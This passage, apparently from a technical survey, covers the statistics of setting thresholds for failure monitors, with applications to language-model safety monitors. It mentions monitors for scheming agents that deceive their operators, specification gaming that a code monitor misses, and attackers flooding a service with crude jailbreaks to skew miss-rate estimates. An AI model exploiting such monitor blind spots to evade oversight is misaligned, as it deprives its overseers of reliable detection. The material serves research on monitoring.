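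Straight-line boundaries don't meet this condition, because half-planes can intersect to form polygons with any number of sides, and the class of all such polygons has infinite VC dimension. For example, suppose nearly all acceptable items lie on a circle. However many examples the developer has, some straight line can separate the next item on the circle from all of them. The monitor therefore has to treat almost every new acceptable item as a possible failure.

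The monitor may also have to be one of the rules in the family, perhaps because operators want a rule they can read. Ben-David and colleagues proved that this is possible exactly when the family has a finite VC dimension and meets one more condition. For any set of examples, there must be a limited list of rules that all fit the examples, and only a small share of the list may accept any given item still in doubt. The monitor is then a rule drawn at random from the list. If at most one rule in ten accepts each doubtful item, any particular failure has at most a 10% chance of getting through.

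They found families for which randomised learners succeed but no deterministic one does, so randomness helps here as it did in the adversarial game. The guarantee requires that failures don't depend on which rule the monitor drew, so an attacker who can keep probing the same rule may find a failure it accepts.

Straight lines can become learnable if concentration is limited. Lee and colleagues showed that every family with a finite VC dimension becomes learnable if the developer also has samples from a reference distribution that satisfies their assumption. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of examples needed is the VC dimension divided by (εσ)^(2q), where ε is the permitted overall error. For straight lines in a plane, with σ = 1/2, q = 1 and ε = 10%, this is about 1,200 examples.

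But overall error is a poor target when failures are rare. If failures make up 1% of traffic, guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 10% would require ε = 0.1%, for which the same formula gives 12 million examples.

Acceptable examples can't show that an assumption like the purchasing rectangle is false, because a rectangle can be drawn around any finite set of points. The assumption fails if someone makes a fraudulent purchase at an ordinary price in the middle of the day.

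### Failure by definition

A developer can also define failure in terms of something the monitor measures, and then calculate the miss rate without any data. *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) does this for self-driving cars, which predict how other road users will move and plan their own routes accordingly. The monitor looks for wrong predictions that put the car at risk and ignores harmless ones, such as when another car unexpectedly turns away.

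The car's planner assigns each situation a cost, which is higher when a collision is closer. At each moment, the prediction system implies a distribution of likely costs. Farid and colleagues define an anomaly as an observed cost in the top 5% of that distribution. The monitor draws M costs from the distribution, uses one of them as its threshold, and raises an alarm if the observed cost is at least that high.

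The number of drawn costs that fall in the top 5% follows a binomial distribution, which gives limits on both error rates before anyone collects driving data. Suppose the monitor draws 59 costs. If it raises an alarm only when the observed cost reaches the highest drawn cost, the false-alarm rate is at most 4.8%, but the limit on the miss rate is 95.2%. If it raises an alarm when the observed cost reaches the seventh highest, the miss rate is at most 2.7%, but the limit on the false-alarm rate is 97.3%. The two limits always add up to 100%, so only one can be useful at a time.

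Farid and colleagues tested both kinds of calibration on 2,568 short stretches of driving. They labelled dangerous prediction errors by looking at plots of the predicted and actual paths, without using the planner's costs.

| Calibration | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms limited to 5% | 3.4% | 28.8% |
| Misses limited to 5% | 4.2% | 13.9% |

The limit on misses failed, although the limit on false alarms held. The theorem was correct for anomalies as Farid and colleagues had defined them, but the people labelling the plots counted a broader range of errors as dangerous. When Farid and colleagues used the labels to find the best threshold, it treated roughly the top 35% of predicted costs as anomalous, instead of the top 5%.

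They think the small share of dangerous errors, 3.5% of the data, also contributed. With about 90 such cases, the measured miss rate is less precise, but that seems unlikely to explain a rate nearly three times the limit. The monitor was still useful. At the best threshold, its false-alarm rate was 8.4% and its miss rate was 7.9%, so both can be low together even though the theory guarantees only one. They suggest using a small dataset to choose a better definition, which would help but would need the labelled failures that calibration without data was meant to avoid.

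A language-model monitor can have the same problem. A developer might define a false report as a reply that contradicts what a function returned, and build a monitor that catches every one. Users would also object if the function reported success and the assistant repeated it, but the playlist contained the wrong songs. The monitor would miss all of these cases, yet its miss rate would still be zero by the developer's definition.

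### A limit that no monitor can beat

Even a developer who knew Q exactly could not always build a good monitor, because P and Q may overlap. Their *total variation distance*, TV(P,Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same region. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never produce the same item. For a monitor that flags a region F, the detection rate is Q(F) and the false-alarm rate is P(F). These can differ by at most TV(P,Q), so

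false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − TV(P,Q).

With a false-alarm rate of 1% and a total variation distance of 0.5, every monitor misses at least 49% of failures. Suppose, for example, that half of all failures look exactly like acceptable behaviour and the other half look unlike any acceptable behaviour. The best monitor catches all of the second half but only 1% of the first, so it misses 49.5% of failures.

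When false alarms have to be very rare, the limit can be lower than the miss rate of even the best possible monitor. In the bell-curve example, N(0,1) and N(3,1) have a total variation distance of 0.87, so the limit at a false-alarm rate of 1% is a miss rate of 12%, but the best possible monitor misses 25%. For N(0,1) and N(1,1), the limit is 61% and the best monitor misses 91%.

A better threshold can't increase the total variation distance, but giving the monitor more information can, such as the function's error in the playlist example. The relevant distance is therefore the one between P and Q in the data that the monitor reads.

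A large distance between P and Q helps only if the developer knows which behaviours the failures are concentrated in. In El-Yaniv and Nisenson's example with sixteen rare behaviours, the total variation distance between P and the worst Q is 0.75. With a false-alarm limit of 20%, the lowest possible miss rate is therefore 5%. A developer who knew which rare behaviour made up most of the failures could achieve this by always flagging that behaviour, and flagging the common behaviour as often as the limit still allowed. Without that knowledge, no one can guarantee a miss rate below 80%.

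## Estimating the miss rate from unlabelled traffic

Once a monitor is running, its operator can record the scores of all the traffic it reads. Those scores carry information about Q because the traffic includes failures, even if nobody has identified them. Suppose 2% of acceptable conversations score above some level, but 5% of live conversations do. If the acceptable part of the traffic hasn't changed, failures must account for the excess. The impossibility proofs don't rule this out, because they cover methods that use only a sample from P. *HaloScope* (2024) similarly describes a deployed language model's output as a mixture of truthful text and an unknown share of false statements.

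### Subtracting the acceptable traffic

Let F_P(t) be the share of acceptable items that score t or less, and define F_Q(t) for failures and F_mix(t) for unlabelled traffic in the same way. F_Q(t) is then the miss rate at threshold t. A share π of the traffic consists of failures, so

F_mix(t) = (1 − π)F_P(t) + πF_Q(t),

which rearranges to

F_Q(t) = (F_mix(t) − (1 − π)F_P(t))/π.

In the bell-curve example, with acceptable scores from N(0,1) and failures from N(3,1), suppose that π is 10% and t is 2.33. The operator finds that 99% of acceptable items and 91.6% of all traffic score below t. Acceptable items below t make up 0.9 × 99%, or 89.1%, of all traffic, so the other 2.5% must be failures that score below t. Since failures are 10% of traffic, the operator can calculate a miss rate of 25% without identifying any of them.

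Liu and colleagues turn the formula into a way of choosing t:

1. Train the score on acceptable examples. Then score a clean sample, which contains only acceptable items, and a sample of unlabelled traffic. Any training example in the clean sample needs a score from a model that did not train on it.
2. For every observed score u, count the share of each sample that scores u or less.
3. Put the two shares and π into the formula to estimate the miss rate at u.
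4. Set t to the largest u at which the estimated miss rate is no more than a target q, such as 5%.

The largest such u gives the fewest false alarms. The order-statistic method fixed the false-alarm rate and left the miss rate unknown, whereas this method keeps its guarantee on misses even when the score is poor. A poor score forces t so low that the monitor flags a lot of acceptable traffic, but the operator can measure those false alarms on the clean sample.

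The estimated miss rate is a difference between two noisy counts, so it can fall as t rises, or drop below zero. Liu and colleagues tried replacing it with the nearest curve that never falls, and found this didn't help. In one set of simulations, the replacement increased detection from 92% to 98% but also increased false alarms from 5% to 50%.

### How much traffic the guarantee needs

Suppose each sample contains n items. Liu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the miss rate is at most q + ε if

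n > ½ ln(2/(1 − √(1 − δ))) × (1/ε)² × ((2 − π)/π)².

The slack ε covers sampling error. With a target q of 5% and 5 points of slack, the theorem guarantees, with 95% confidence, a detection rate of at least 90%. The last column of the table lists how many clean examples the developer would still need if unlabelled traffic were unlimited, calculated from the same error bound.

| Share of failures, π | Items needed in each sample | Clean examples needed with unlimited traffic |
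|---|---|---|
| 10% | 315,000 | 60,000 |
| 1% | 34.6 million | 7.2 million |
| 0.1% | 3.5 billion | 740 million |

These numbers are so large because the formula divides by π. If each measured curve is off by e, the estimated miss rate can be off by (2 − π)/π times e, which is 19e when π is 10% and 199e when π is 1%. At π = 1%, keeping the error within 5 points requires measuring both curves to within 0.025 points. The last column matters because someone has to check that the clean examples are acceptable, whereas unlabelled traffic takes almost no effort to collect.

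The theorem is conservative because it limits the error at every threshold at once, while the monitor uses only one. In a simulation with 10,000 items in each sample and π at 10%, the theorem would have required about 860,000 items to guarantee the detection rate Liu and colleagues observed. For the bell-curve example, an ordinary normal approximation suggests about 23,000 items at π = 10% and 1.8 million at π = 1%. A better score would also reduce the number needed. If failures followed N(6,1), about 100,000 items would be enough at π = 1%, because almost no acceptable items would score near the threshold and add noise.

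Liu and colleagues suggest enriching the unlabelled sample with failures where possible. Raising π, the share of failures, from 1% to 10% would cut the number of items required from 34.6 million to 315,000. The threshold remains valid for traffic with a different π, as long as the failures come from the same distribution Q. An operator might enrich the sample by drawing from accounts that other users have reported, but then the acceptable conversations from those accounts would have to resemble the clean sample, and the failures would have to resemble failures elsewhere.

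### When only an upper limit on π is known

Operators rarely know π, but they may be able to say that it is no more than some value π′. Putting π′ into the formula gives

(πF_Q(t) + (π′ − π)F_P(t))/π′,

an average of the true miss rate and the share of acceptable items that get through. In effect, the calculation treats some acceptable items as failures.

The calculation never understates the miss rate if F_P(t) ≥ F_mix(t) at every t, a condition that Liu and colleagues call *admissibility*. It means that at every threshold the monitor flags failures at least as often as acceptable items. An intruder who does only the most common thing legitimate users do would break the condition. The operator's samples behind the two curves can show that the condition fails, but the curves never differ by more than π, so sampling noise can easily hide a violation when failures are rare.

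Overstating π is expensive. The next table uses the bell-curve example with a 5% target and unlimited data.

| Value used for π | False-alarm rate | Actual miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 9% | 5% |
| 5% too high | 22% | 1.3% |
| 10% too high | 47% | 0.2% |
| Twice the true value | 90% | Under 0.01% |

Even a score that perfectly separated failures from acceptable items would hardly improve the bottom row. When π′ is twice π, half of the supposed failures are actually acceptable items, so to catch 95% of the supposed failures, the monitor would have to flag all the real ones and 90% of the acceptable ones.

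An operator who knows nothing about π can only use the limit π′ = 1. The formula then reduces to F_mix(t), and the monitor has to flag 95% of all traffic to guarantee 95% detection. Without admissibility, even that guarantee fails, because the 5% of traffic with the lowest scores could contain every failure.

### Results on simulated and real data

Liu and colleagues first tested the method on simulated items with nine measurements. Acceptable items followed a standard bell curve on all nine, while failures had three or four randomly chosen measurements shifted up by 3. The scores came from an Isolation Forest, which separates items with random cuts and rates those that need fewer cuts as more unusual. They gave the method the true π, set a target of 95% detection, and ran each setting 100 times.

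With 10,000 items in each sample, average detection was 95.1% at π = 10% and 91.8% at π = 1%. With only 100 items at π = 1%, it fell to 71%, which isn't surprising since such a sample contains one failure on average. The false alarm rate varied a lot between runs. With 10,000 items and π = 1%, the median was 0.6%, but the average was 5.4% because some runs produced a very low threshold.

For more realistic tests, they took six classification data sets from UCI's public machine learning repository and treated some classes in each as acceptable and the rest as failures. At π = 40%, detection was between 94% and 95% on all six. At 10%, it ranged from 90% to 95%, and most of the low figures came from the smaller data sets.

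False-alarm rates ranged from 0.06% to 85.05%. They were lowest on Shuttle, where the two score distributions barely overlap, and highest on Covertype, a dataset of forest land classified by its trees. On Covertype, the monitor caught 95% of failures but also flagged 85% of acceptable items, so it did only slightly better than chance. On Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, it flagged about two thirds of acceptable items. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the work, reported a much narrower range of 3.6% to 26.9% for UCI data, with different sample sizes. Neither range is much help in predicting how a language-model monitor would perform.

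Overstating π also raised false alarms in practice. When Liu and colleagues added up to one percentage point to the true π, detection rose by at most 4.7 points, but false alarms rose by as much as 24.6 points. On Shuttle, where the true π was 10%, using 10.4% raised the false-alarm rate from 0.2% to 3.6%, and using 10.8% raised it to 17.4%. The formula predicts the last jump. At 10.8%, more than 5% of the supposed failures are acceptable items, so even an excellent score has to flag many acceptable items.

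### Learning a better score from the same traffic

The Covertype result reflects a poor score, and unlabelled traffic can help improve the score too. Blanchard and colleagues train a classifier to tell the clean sample from the traffic, instead of looking for low density. A single failure in a crowded region looks ordinary, but many failures there make the traffic denser than the clean sample, and a classifier can learn this difference.

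They show that this leads to the best possible monitor. With p and q as the densities of acceptable items and failures, and p_mix as the density of traffic,

p_mix(x)/p(x) = (1 − π) + π q(x)/p(x).

The right-hand side rises with q(x)/p(x) whenever π is above zero. Ranking items by how over-represented they are in traffic therefore gives the same order as the Neyman-Pearson rule, and the developer doesn't need to know π.

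In the earlier example of an assistant with three kinds of behaviour, clean items follow P = (0.06, 0.09, 0.85) and failures follow Q = (0.01, 0.02, 0.97). If the share of failures in traffic, π, is 10%, the traffic follows (0.055, 0.083, 0.862). Only the third kind is more common in traffic than in the clean sample, so it is the right one to flag first. The difference is only 1.2 percentage points, so the developer would need several thousand items in each sample to detect it reliably.

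Rare failures again make this much harder. Blanchard and colleagues fix a false-alarm limit and minimise misses, the reverse of Liu and colleagues' aim. They prove that an error in separating clean items from traffic can grow by a factor of 1/π when converted to an error in the miss rate. If failures make up 1% of traffic (π = 1%), a classifier that lets through 0.5 percentage points more of the traffic than the best one, at the same false-alarm rate, could miss 50 percentage points more of the failures.

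If π is zero, the clean sample and the traffic come from the same distribution, and the classifier can do no better than chance. Blanchard and colleagues address this by mixing a small share of artificial, evenly scattered points into the traffic. If the traffic contains no failures, the classifier learns to flag items in low-density regions, as a one-class method would. If it does contain failures, they outnumber the artificial points and largely determine what the classifier flags. The method therefore relies on the assumption that failures are evenly spread only when the traffic provides no better information about them.

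Liu and colleagues also scored items with classifiers trained to separate clean items from traffic, and found that these scores worked better than the Isolation Forest's on Covertype. Such scores can rank items without π, but turning their counts into a miss rate still requires it.

### Why traffic alone does not reveal π

Two explanations with very different miss rates can fit the same unlabelled traffic. In the first, 1% of conversations are failures, and all of them are unusual enough for the monitor to catch 95% of them. In the second, 5% are failures. A fifth of these are the same unusual ones, and the rest look exactly like acceptable conversations. The traffic has the same distribution in both cases, so no amount of it can show which explanation is right. If the monitor flags 1% of acceptable conversations, its miss rate is 5% in the first case and about 80% in the second.

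Blanchard and colleagues show that the data do determine the smallest share of failures that could explain the traffic. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (2023) sets out the formula, which in the notation used here is

π_min = 1 − min p_mix(x)/p(x) = π(1 − min q(x)/p(x)).

Here min is the lowest value over all x, or the limit if the ratio only approaches it. The smallest share equals the true π only if q/p gets arbitrarily close to zero somewhere, so that some acceptable behaviour almost never occurs among failures. This condition, called *irreducibility*, means that Q can't be written as a mixture of P and another distribution.

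Irreducibility can hold even when the two score distributions overlap a good deal. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) notes that it holds for two bell curves with different means, provided the unknown one is no more spread out than the known one. For example, it holds when acceptable scores follow N(0,1) and failures follow N(3,1). But if the failures have a standard deviation of 2, q/p never drops below 0.11, and even unlimited data would give an estimate of π that is 11% too low. An operator who used that estimate to aim for a 5% miss rate would miss 13% of failures.

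The guarantee on misses requires an upper limit on π, but unlabelled traffic can only provide a lower limit. Suppose a monitor flags 1% of acceptable items and 3% of all traffic. At least (3% − 1%)/(100% − 1%), or about 2%, of the traffic must be failures. Blanchard and colleagues turn this into a lower confidence bound by adding an allowance for sampling error. The bound can refute an operator's belief that π is below 1% but cannot confirm it.

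Blanchard and colleagues also prove that no useful upper confidence bound can hold for all distributions, even under irreducibility, unless the number of possible inputs is finite. For example, failures could match acceptable behaviour except that they never include one acceptable phrase, which is so rare that neither sample is likely to contain it. Such a Q is irreducible, yet traffic made up entirely of these failures would look like traffic with none. In 2018, Liu and colleagues believed that someone would find a method that guarantees an upper limit on π. In their 2022 paper, they instead cite Blanchard and colleagues' proof and leave the limit to experts who know the application. Human review of a random sample of traffic can also provide an upper limit.

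### What estimators of π assume

Many methods nevertheless estimate π, and most assume irreducibility or something stricter. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) uses and explains one of these, Best Bin Estimation. Applied to a monitor, this method computes the ratio F_mix(c)/F_P(c) for the most ordinary items, those scoring below some level c. If no failures score that low, the ratio equals 1 − π. Failures below c can only increase it, so the method computes the ratio at many levels and takes the smallest.

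In the bell-curve example with π = 10%, 50% of acceptable items and 45.01% of traffic score below zero. The ratio of traffic to acceptable items is 0.9003, which gives an estimate for π of 9.97%. But if some failures look as ordinary as anything in the acceptable data, they raise the ratio at every level, and the estimate is too low.

Liu and colleagues compared nine estimators on simulated data with π at 10%, 20% and 40%. Most improved as the samples grew, but two tended to underestimate π and five to overestimate it. When they used five of the nine to set thresholds on the UCI data, four performed similarly, with detection and false alarm rates that approached those for the true π as the samples grew. The fifth consistently overestimated π and produced many false alarms. Their new estimator was among the best overall, but with Isolation Forest scores it seriously underestimated π on Covertype.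 They recommend computing three of the estimates and using their own only if all three agree. These results may not apply to a chatbot with one failure in 10,000 conversations, because its π is 0.01%, far below the simulated values.

*Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence* (Hirose, Narahara and Kanamori, 2026) replaces irreducibility with an assumption of conditional independence, for example that the length of a conversation is unrelated to the time of day among failures. A developer can try a value of π, subtract the matching amount of acceptable traffic, and check whether length and time are unrelated in what remains. If the value is wrong, the two will generally be related. This can work even when every acceptable behaviour also occurs among failures.

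Assuming independence has the advantage that data can count against it. Kanamori, Hirose and Yamamoto (2026), in *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence*, explain that unlabelled mixtures generally can't be used to test irreducibility, because it concerns a distribution that nobody observes. Independence can be checked on the estimated failures, although passing the check doesn't prove that it holds for the real ones. The assumption may also be too strong for AI failures, which come in several kinds. If jailbreaks are long and mostly happen at night, while false reports are short and mostly happen during working hours, length and time will be related across all failures.

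### The clean sample must match the traffic

All of this assumes that the clean sample represents the acceptable part of the traffic. The formula treats any difference between the two as the result of failures and divides it by π. Suppose π is 1% and the average score of acceptable traffic has risen by one hundredth of a standard deviation since the developer collected the clean sample. Near the threshold for a 5% miss rate in the bell-curve example, this shift lowers the estimated miss rate by about 16 points, but it would barely affect a threshold set to limit false alarms.

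Traffic that an existing monitor has passed makes an unrepresentative clean sample. The safe records that a monitor passes differ systematically from the safe records that it flags, so they are a poor guide to what a false alarm looks like. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) explain this problem in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*. They studied alarms from safety monitors for AI agents and found that between 39.4% and 57.9% were false, depending on the monitor and the data.

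The shortcut also makes a monitor look much better than it is. Suppose π is 1%, the existing threshold is 2.33, and the clean sample contains only acceptable items that scored below it. The calculation then counts every acceptable item above 2.33 as a failure that the monitor has caught. With a target miss rate of 5%, it gives a threshold of about 2.7, at which the monitor actually misses 39% of failures. A random sample of traffic avoids this problem if people who can't see the scores remove the failures.

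### When the failures change

The guarantee also assumes that future failures come from the same Q as those already in the traffic. Liu and colleagues find this reasonable for their motivating example, a survey of freshwater insects that may include unfamiliar species. They say that such a guarantee makes no sense against an adversary, whose choices don't follow a fixed distribution. For example, an attacker can switch to a new jailbreak at any time.

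Public misuse may change more slowly. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) trained a jailbreak detector on one month of labelled data and tested it on the following nine months. The detector's performance declined, although both error rates stayed fairly low. Regularly retraining it on its own labels was enough to keep up with new jailbreaks, which the researchers attribute to the slow pace of change. Last month's traffic may therefore be a fair guide to this month's common jailbreaks, but we can't infer from this experiment how an attacker who targets one particular monitor would behave.

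Even slow change is a problem when the required sample is large, because collecting it takes time. At a million conversations a day, an operator would need five weeks to collect the 34.6 million items that the theorem requires at π = 1%. At π = 0.1%, collection would take more than nine years, and the developer would long since have replaced the models that produced the first failures in the sample.

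A new model can also change Q suddenly. In the earlier example where retraining raised the miss rate from 47.5% to 90%, an estimate based on traffic from before the retraining would still be 47.5%. The operator has to start collecting traffic again after each such update, and fixing failures makes this slower because it lowers π. If retraining halves the share of failures, the theorem requires about four times as much traffic.

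Even when Q is stable, the estimated miss rate is an average over all failures, so common failures dominate it. If 95% of failures are copies of one crude jailbreak that the monitor always catches, the monitor can miss every other failure and still have a miss rate of 5%. An attacker could cause this by flooding the service with crude attempts while the operator is collecting traffic.

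## Using stand-in failures to tune the threshold

Estimating misses from traffic requires a running monitor and enough failures in that traffic. A developer who wants an estimate before launch can instead make or borrow examples of bad behaviour and see how many the monitor catches. These stand-ins can help train a score, choose between scores, or set the threshold t to limit misses. An operator who has already fixed a false-alarm limit doesn't need them to set t.

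### Where stand-ins come from

The easiest stand-ins to produce are random numbers. In *Interpretable, Multidimensional, Multimodal Anomaly Detection with Negative Sampling*, Sipple (2020) finds the lowest and highest value of each measurement among ordinary examples, widens each range slightly, and draws points uniformly at random from the resulting box. A classifier then learns to tell these points from the ordinary examples, much as Steinwart and colleagues proposed. By 2020 the method was in use on more than 15,000 climate-control and power-meter devices in 145 office buildings.

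Some random points land among ordinary examples and get the wrong label. If the box is 10% wider than the ordinary range in every direction, this could happen to as many as 83% of the points when each has two measurements, but to at most 0.007% when each has a hundred. However, adding measurements also makes the stand-ins very easy to catch. With a hundred measurements, a typical random point has about nine values outside the ordinary range, so a monitor that only checked ranges would catch nearly all of them. It would still miss one of Sipple's examples of a fault, a room whose temperature and thermostat setting are each normal but no longer move together.

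Random noise works even less well for pictures. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, distorted photographs with noise and found that the classifier memorised the pattern without getting better at detecting anything else. They had more success with large collections of real photographs and text that were unrelated to the classifier's task. In this method, outlier exposure, training minimises

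(loss on familiar items) + λ × (loss on outliers),

where λ sets the weight of the outliers, and the loss on an outlier is low if the classifier spreads its confidence evenly over its classes.

One of their classifiers sorted newsgroup posts by topic. Training it with Wikipedia sentences as outliers cut its false-alarm rate from 42.4% to 4.9%, with the threshold set to catch 90% of other unfamiliar text. Outlier exposure also helped with the house numbers that image models trained on CIFAR-10 had failed to recognize as unfamiliar. One such model had ranked a random house number as more suspicious than a random CIFAR-10 photograph only 16% of the time, and outlier exposure raised this to 76%.

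*Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) reports that the method struggles when acceptable data are very diverse or anomalies are subtle, and that random photographs help little in finding manufacturing defects. A general-purpose assistant probably presents both difficulties, since its users ask about almost everything and a false report can differ from a true one by a word.

Language models can also generate examples of bad behaviour on request. *Constitutional Black Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM* generates synthetic records of agents' actions from a written description of scheming, in which an AI agent deceives the people it works for. Another language model, the monitor, reads each record and rates how suspicious it looks from 1 to 10.

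Stand-ins can work well. A talk at the Actionable Interpretability workshop described activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. The researchers trained them on synthetic data to spot conversations that might lead to serious harm. On varied real conversations, the probes' average AUC was above 0.91. This is good evidence that they rank risky conversations above others, but a developer can't use an AUC to decide where to put the threshold.

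Finally, a developer may have real failures of some other type. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to recognise safety violations in computer code. Its miss rate on new examples of such violations fell from 59% to zero, with a false-alarm rate of 3%. But the same monitor missed 86% of coding cases of *specification gaming*, where a model exploits a loophole instead of doing the task. After training on the full collection of 153,581 examples, the miss rate on specification gaming rose from 49% to 70%. False alarms fell, so the monitor may partly have become more reluctant to flag anything.

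### What 59 caught stand-ins prove

Suppose the developer fixes a threshold, then tests the monitor on 59 independent stand-ins, and it catches them all. By the same calculation as for false alarms, the developer can be 95% confident that the miss rate is at most 5% on Q′, the distribution that produced the stand-ins. If the monitor misses one, the developer needs 93 stand-ins to make the same claim.

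As with false alarms, the examples have to be independent. Fifty-nine rewrites of three jailbreaks provide much less evidence than 59 separate jailbreaks.

The test on its own says nothing about Q, the distribution of real failures. But the miss rates on Q and Q′ are both probabilities of a score at or below t, so they differ by at most the total variation distance:

miss rate on Q ≤ miss rate on Q′ + TV,

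where TV is the distance between the score distributions of the real failures and the stand-ins. In the next table, acceptable scores follow N(0,1), stand-ins follow N(3,1), and the developer has set t at 1.36, which misses 5% of stand-ins and flags 9% of acceptable items.

| Scores of real failures | TV from the stand-ins | Highest miss rate the bound allows | Actual miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
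| N(3,1) | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| N(2,1) | 0.38 | 43% | 26% |
| N(1,1) | 0.68 | 73% | 64% |
| N(4,1) | 0.38 | 43% | 0.4% |

Stand-ins can look nothing like the real failures, as long as their scores match. This may help explain why Hendrycks and colleagues' house-number classifier learned to detect emojis after training on photographs of natural scenes. But a match under one scoring method may not hold under another, so a developer who changes the method has to reconsider how far the stand-ins' scores are from those of real failures. Nobody can measure that distance without a sample of real failures, and a developer with a large enough sample could set the threshold on those failures directly.

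The last row of the table suggests that a developer can get around this by making the stand-ins harder to catch than real failures. If real failures tend to score higher than the stand-ins, the stand-in miss rate is a safe upper limit on the real miss rate, however large the distance is. But this causes more false alarms. If the stand-ins followed N(2,1) while real failures followed N(3,1), a 5% miss rate on the stand-ins would require t = 0.36, which flags 36% of acceptable items instead of 9%. The developer also has to judge, without having seen the real failures, that the stand-ins are harder.

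### When labelled failures do exist

A developer who has labelled examples of the failures in question can calibrate on them much as on acceptable examples. Li, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Wrap*, do this for any score by calculating two limits on t:

1. The acceptable calibration examples give the lowest threshold that keeps false alarms within their limit, by the order-statistic method.
2. The labelled failures give the highest threshold that keeps misses within their limit, by the same method with low scores in place of high ones.

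To limit misses to 5% with 95% confidence, the developer again needs at least 59 labelled failures. Schirmer and colleagues count both misses and false alarms per conversation, so a developer following their method would use the highest score from each unsafe conversation.

The limit on false alarms sets a minimum for the threshold t, and the limit on misses sets a maximum. Any t between them meets both limits, but often the minimum is above the maximum and no t meets both. In the bell-curve example with failures at N(3,1), limiting false alarms to 5% requires t to be at least 1.64, while limiting misses to 5% requires it to be at most 1.36. The operator could send items that score between 1.36 and 1.64 to a human reviewer, which would be 3.8% of acceptable items and the same share of failures. Without reviewers, the lowest limit that both error rates can meet is 6.7%, at t = 1.5.

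When the limits conflict like this, PAC-Wrap raises both by 10 percentage points at a time until they are compatible. Li, Ji and colleagues started from 5% on three public data sets and ended at 15%, 25% and 35%. The 15% limits were for a set of celebrity photographs in which the detector had to find bald people. The original threshold missed 2.9% of them and flagged 45.6% of everyone else, while the new one missed 12.1% and flagged 9.7%. Strictly speaking, trying several limits on the same data requires adjusting the confidence level, because each attempt is another chance to be misled by an unrepresentative sample.

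These limits hold with high confidence for the particular calibration set, which matters as much for misses as for false alarms. On images of handwritten digits, Li, Ji and colleagues compared PAC-Wrap with a method whose 5% limits hold only on average. The other method exceeded the limits in close to half of 300 simulated calibrations, while PAC-Wrap exceeded them in fewer than 5%.

The guarantee covers only failures from the same distribution as the labelled ones. If 80% of future failures come from that distribution and the rest are a new kind, a 5% limit on the miss rate for the known kind allows an overall miss rate of up to 24%, because the monitor could miss every failure of the new kind.

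### A controlled test with image classifiers

Dang, Delmas and colleagues tested whether stand-in failures help to set a threshold in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024). Their monitors try to flag an image classifier's wrong answers, so an unfamiliar image counts as acceptable if the classifier labels it correctly. They built 24 monitors, one for each combination of three image collections, two neural networks and four scores, including the Mahalanobis distance and the classifier's confidence.

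They then exposed each monitor to nine threats, three of each type:

- *Novelty*: images of things that belong to none of the classifier's classes.
- *Changed conditions*: brightened, blurred or pixelated versions of ordinary images.
- *Attacks*: images that an algorithm has altered to make the classifier fail.

Dang and colleagues used each of the nine threats in turn as the target, with the other eight as stand-ins, which gave 216 combinations of monitor and target. For each combination, they set the threshold separately on four tuning sets: ordinary images alone, ordinary images plus the target threat, ordinary images plus the other eight threats, and ordinary images plus all nine. They tested each threshold on fresh ordinary images and fresh examples of the target.

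They had planned to choose the threshold with the highest F1 score, the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of alarms that are correct. But in 116 of 864 runs this produced a threshold so low that the monitor rejected every test image. They therefore compared two alternatives. One was F1 after duplicating examples from whichever class was scarcer. The other was the *g-mean*,

√(detection rate × (1 − false-alarm rate)),

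which doesn't depend on the proportion of failures in the tuning set.

Tuning worked best on ordinary images plus the target threat, and less well without the target. Testing a monitor on the same threat used to tune it therefore overstates how well it will handle an unforeseen one. Adding the target made no significant difference when the tuning set already contained the eight other threats, apparently because the target's examples were too small a share of the set to move the threshold.

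Adding the eight stand-in threats to ordinary images helped when the developer picked the threshold using F1 and hurt when the developer used the g-mean. Dang and colleagues then compared the better version of each approach. Tuning on ordinary images alone with the g-mean gave higher g-means on the test than tuning with stand-ins and F1, and the F1 scores were similar. They conclude that a developer who doesn't know which threats to expect should tune on ordinary data alone.

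Their most detailed example shows how much the choice of tuning set can matter. The monitor uses the Mahalanobis distance on CIFAR-10 to detect an attack called FGSM. Every row uses the same score, with an AUC of 0.85, and only the threshold changes.

| Tuning set | Misses (g-mean) | False alarms (g-mean) | Misses (F1) | False alarms (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 9% | 32% | 3% | 45% |
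| Plus the target threat | 12% | 29% | 9% | 32% |
| Plus the other eight threats | 39% | 16% | 6% | 35% |

Dang and colleagues attribute the 39% to the variety of the stand-ins. Some of the altered images were far from ordinary, but the classifier labelled them correctly. These counted as acceptable items with high scores, so using the g-mean to choose the threshold led to a higher one that let them through. Dang and colleagues chose this example partly because the results differed so much, so it is more dramatic than most.

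The experiment is of limited use to the developer of a safety monitor for two reasons. First, the classifiers got between 7% and 27% of the ordinary images wrong, so every tuning set contained labelled failures of an everyday kind. A developer with no labelled failures could not calculate a g-mean. Second, both measures ignore how rare real failures are. All but one of the thresholds in the table raised alarms on at least 29% of acceptable traffic, and few operators could review that many. The remaining threshold had a lower alarm rate but missed 39% of failures.

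Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with language-model monitors. A later result on microscope images of tissue from drug-safety tests suggests the same about unforeseen failures. *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) describes choosing settings that kept the miss rate at or below 0.25% on a validation set with no new kinds of abnormality. Every method's miss rate was substantially higher on the test set, which included new kinds.

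### How varied, and in what proportions

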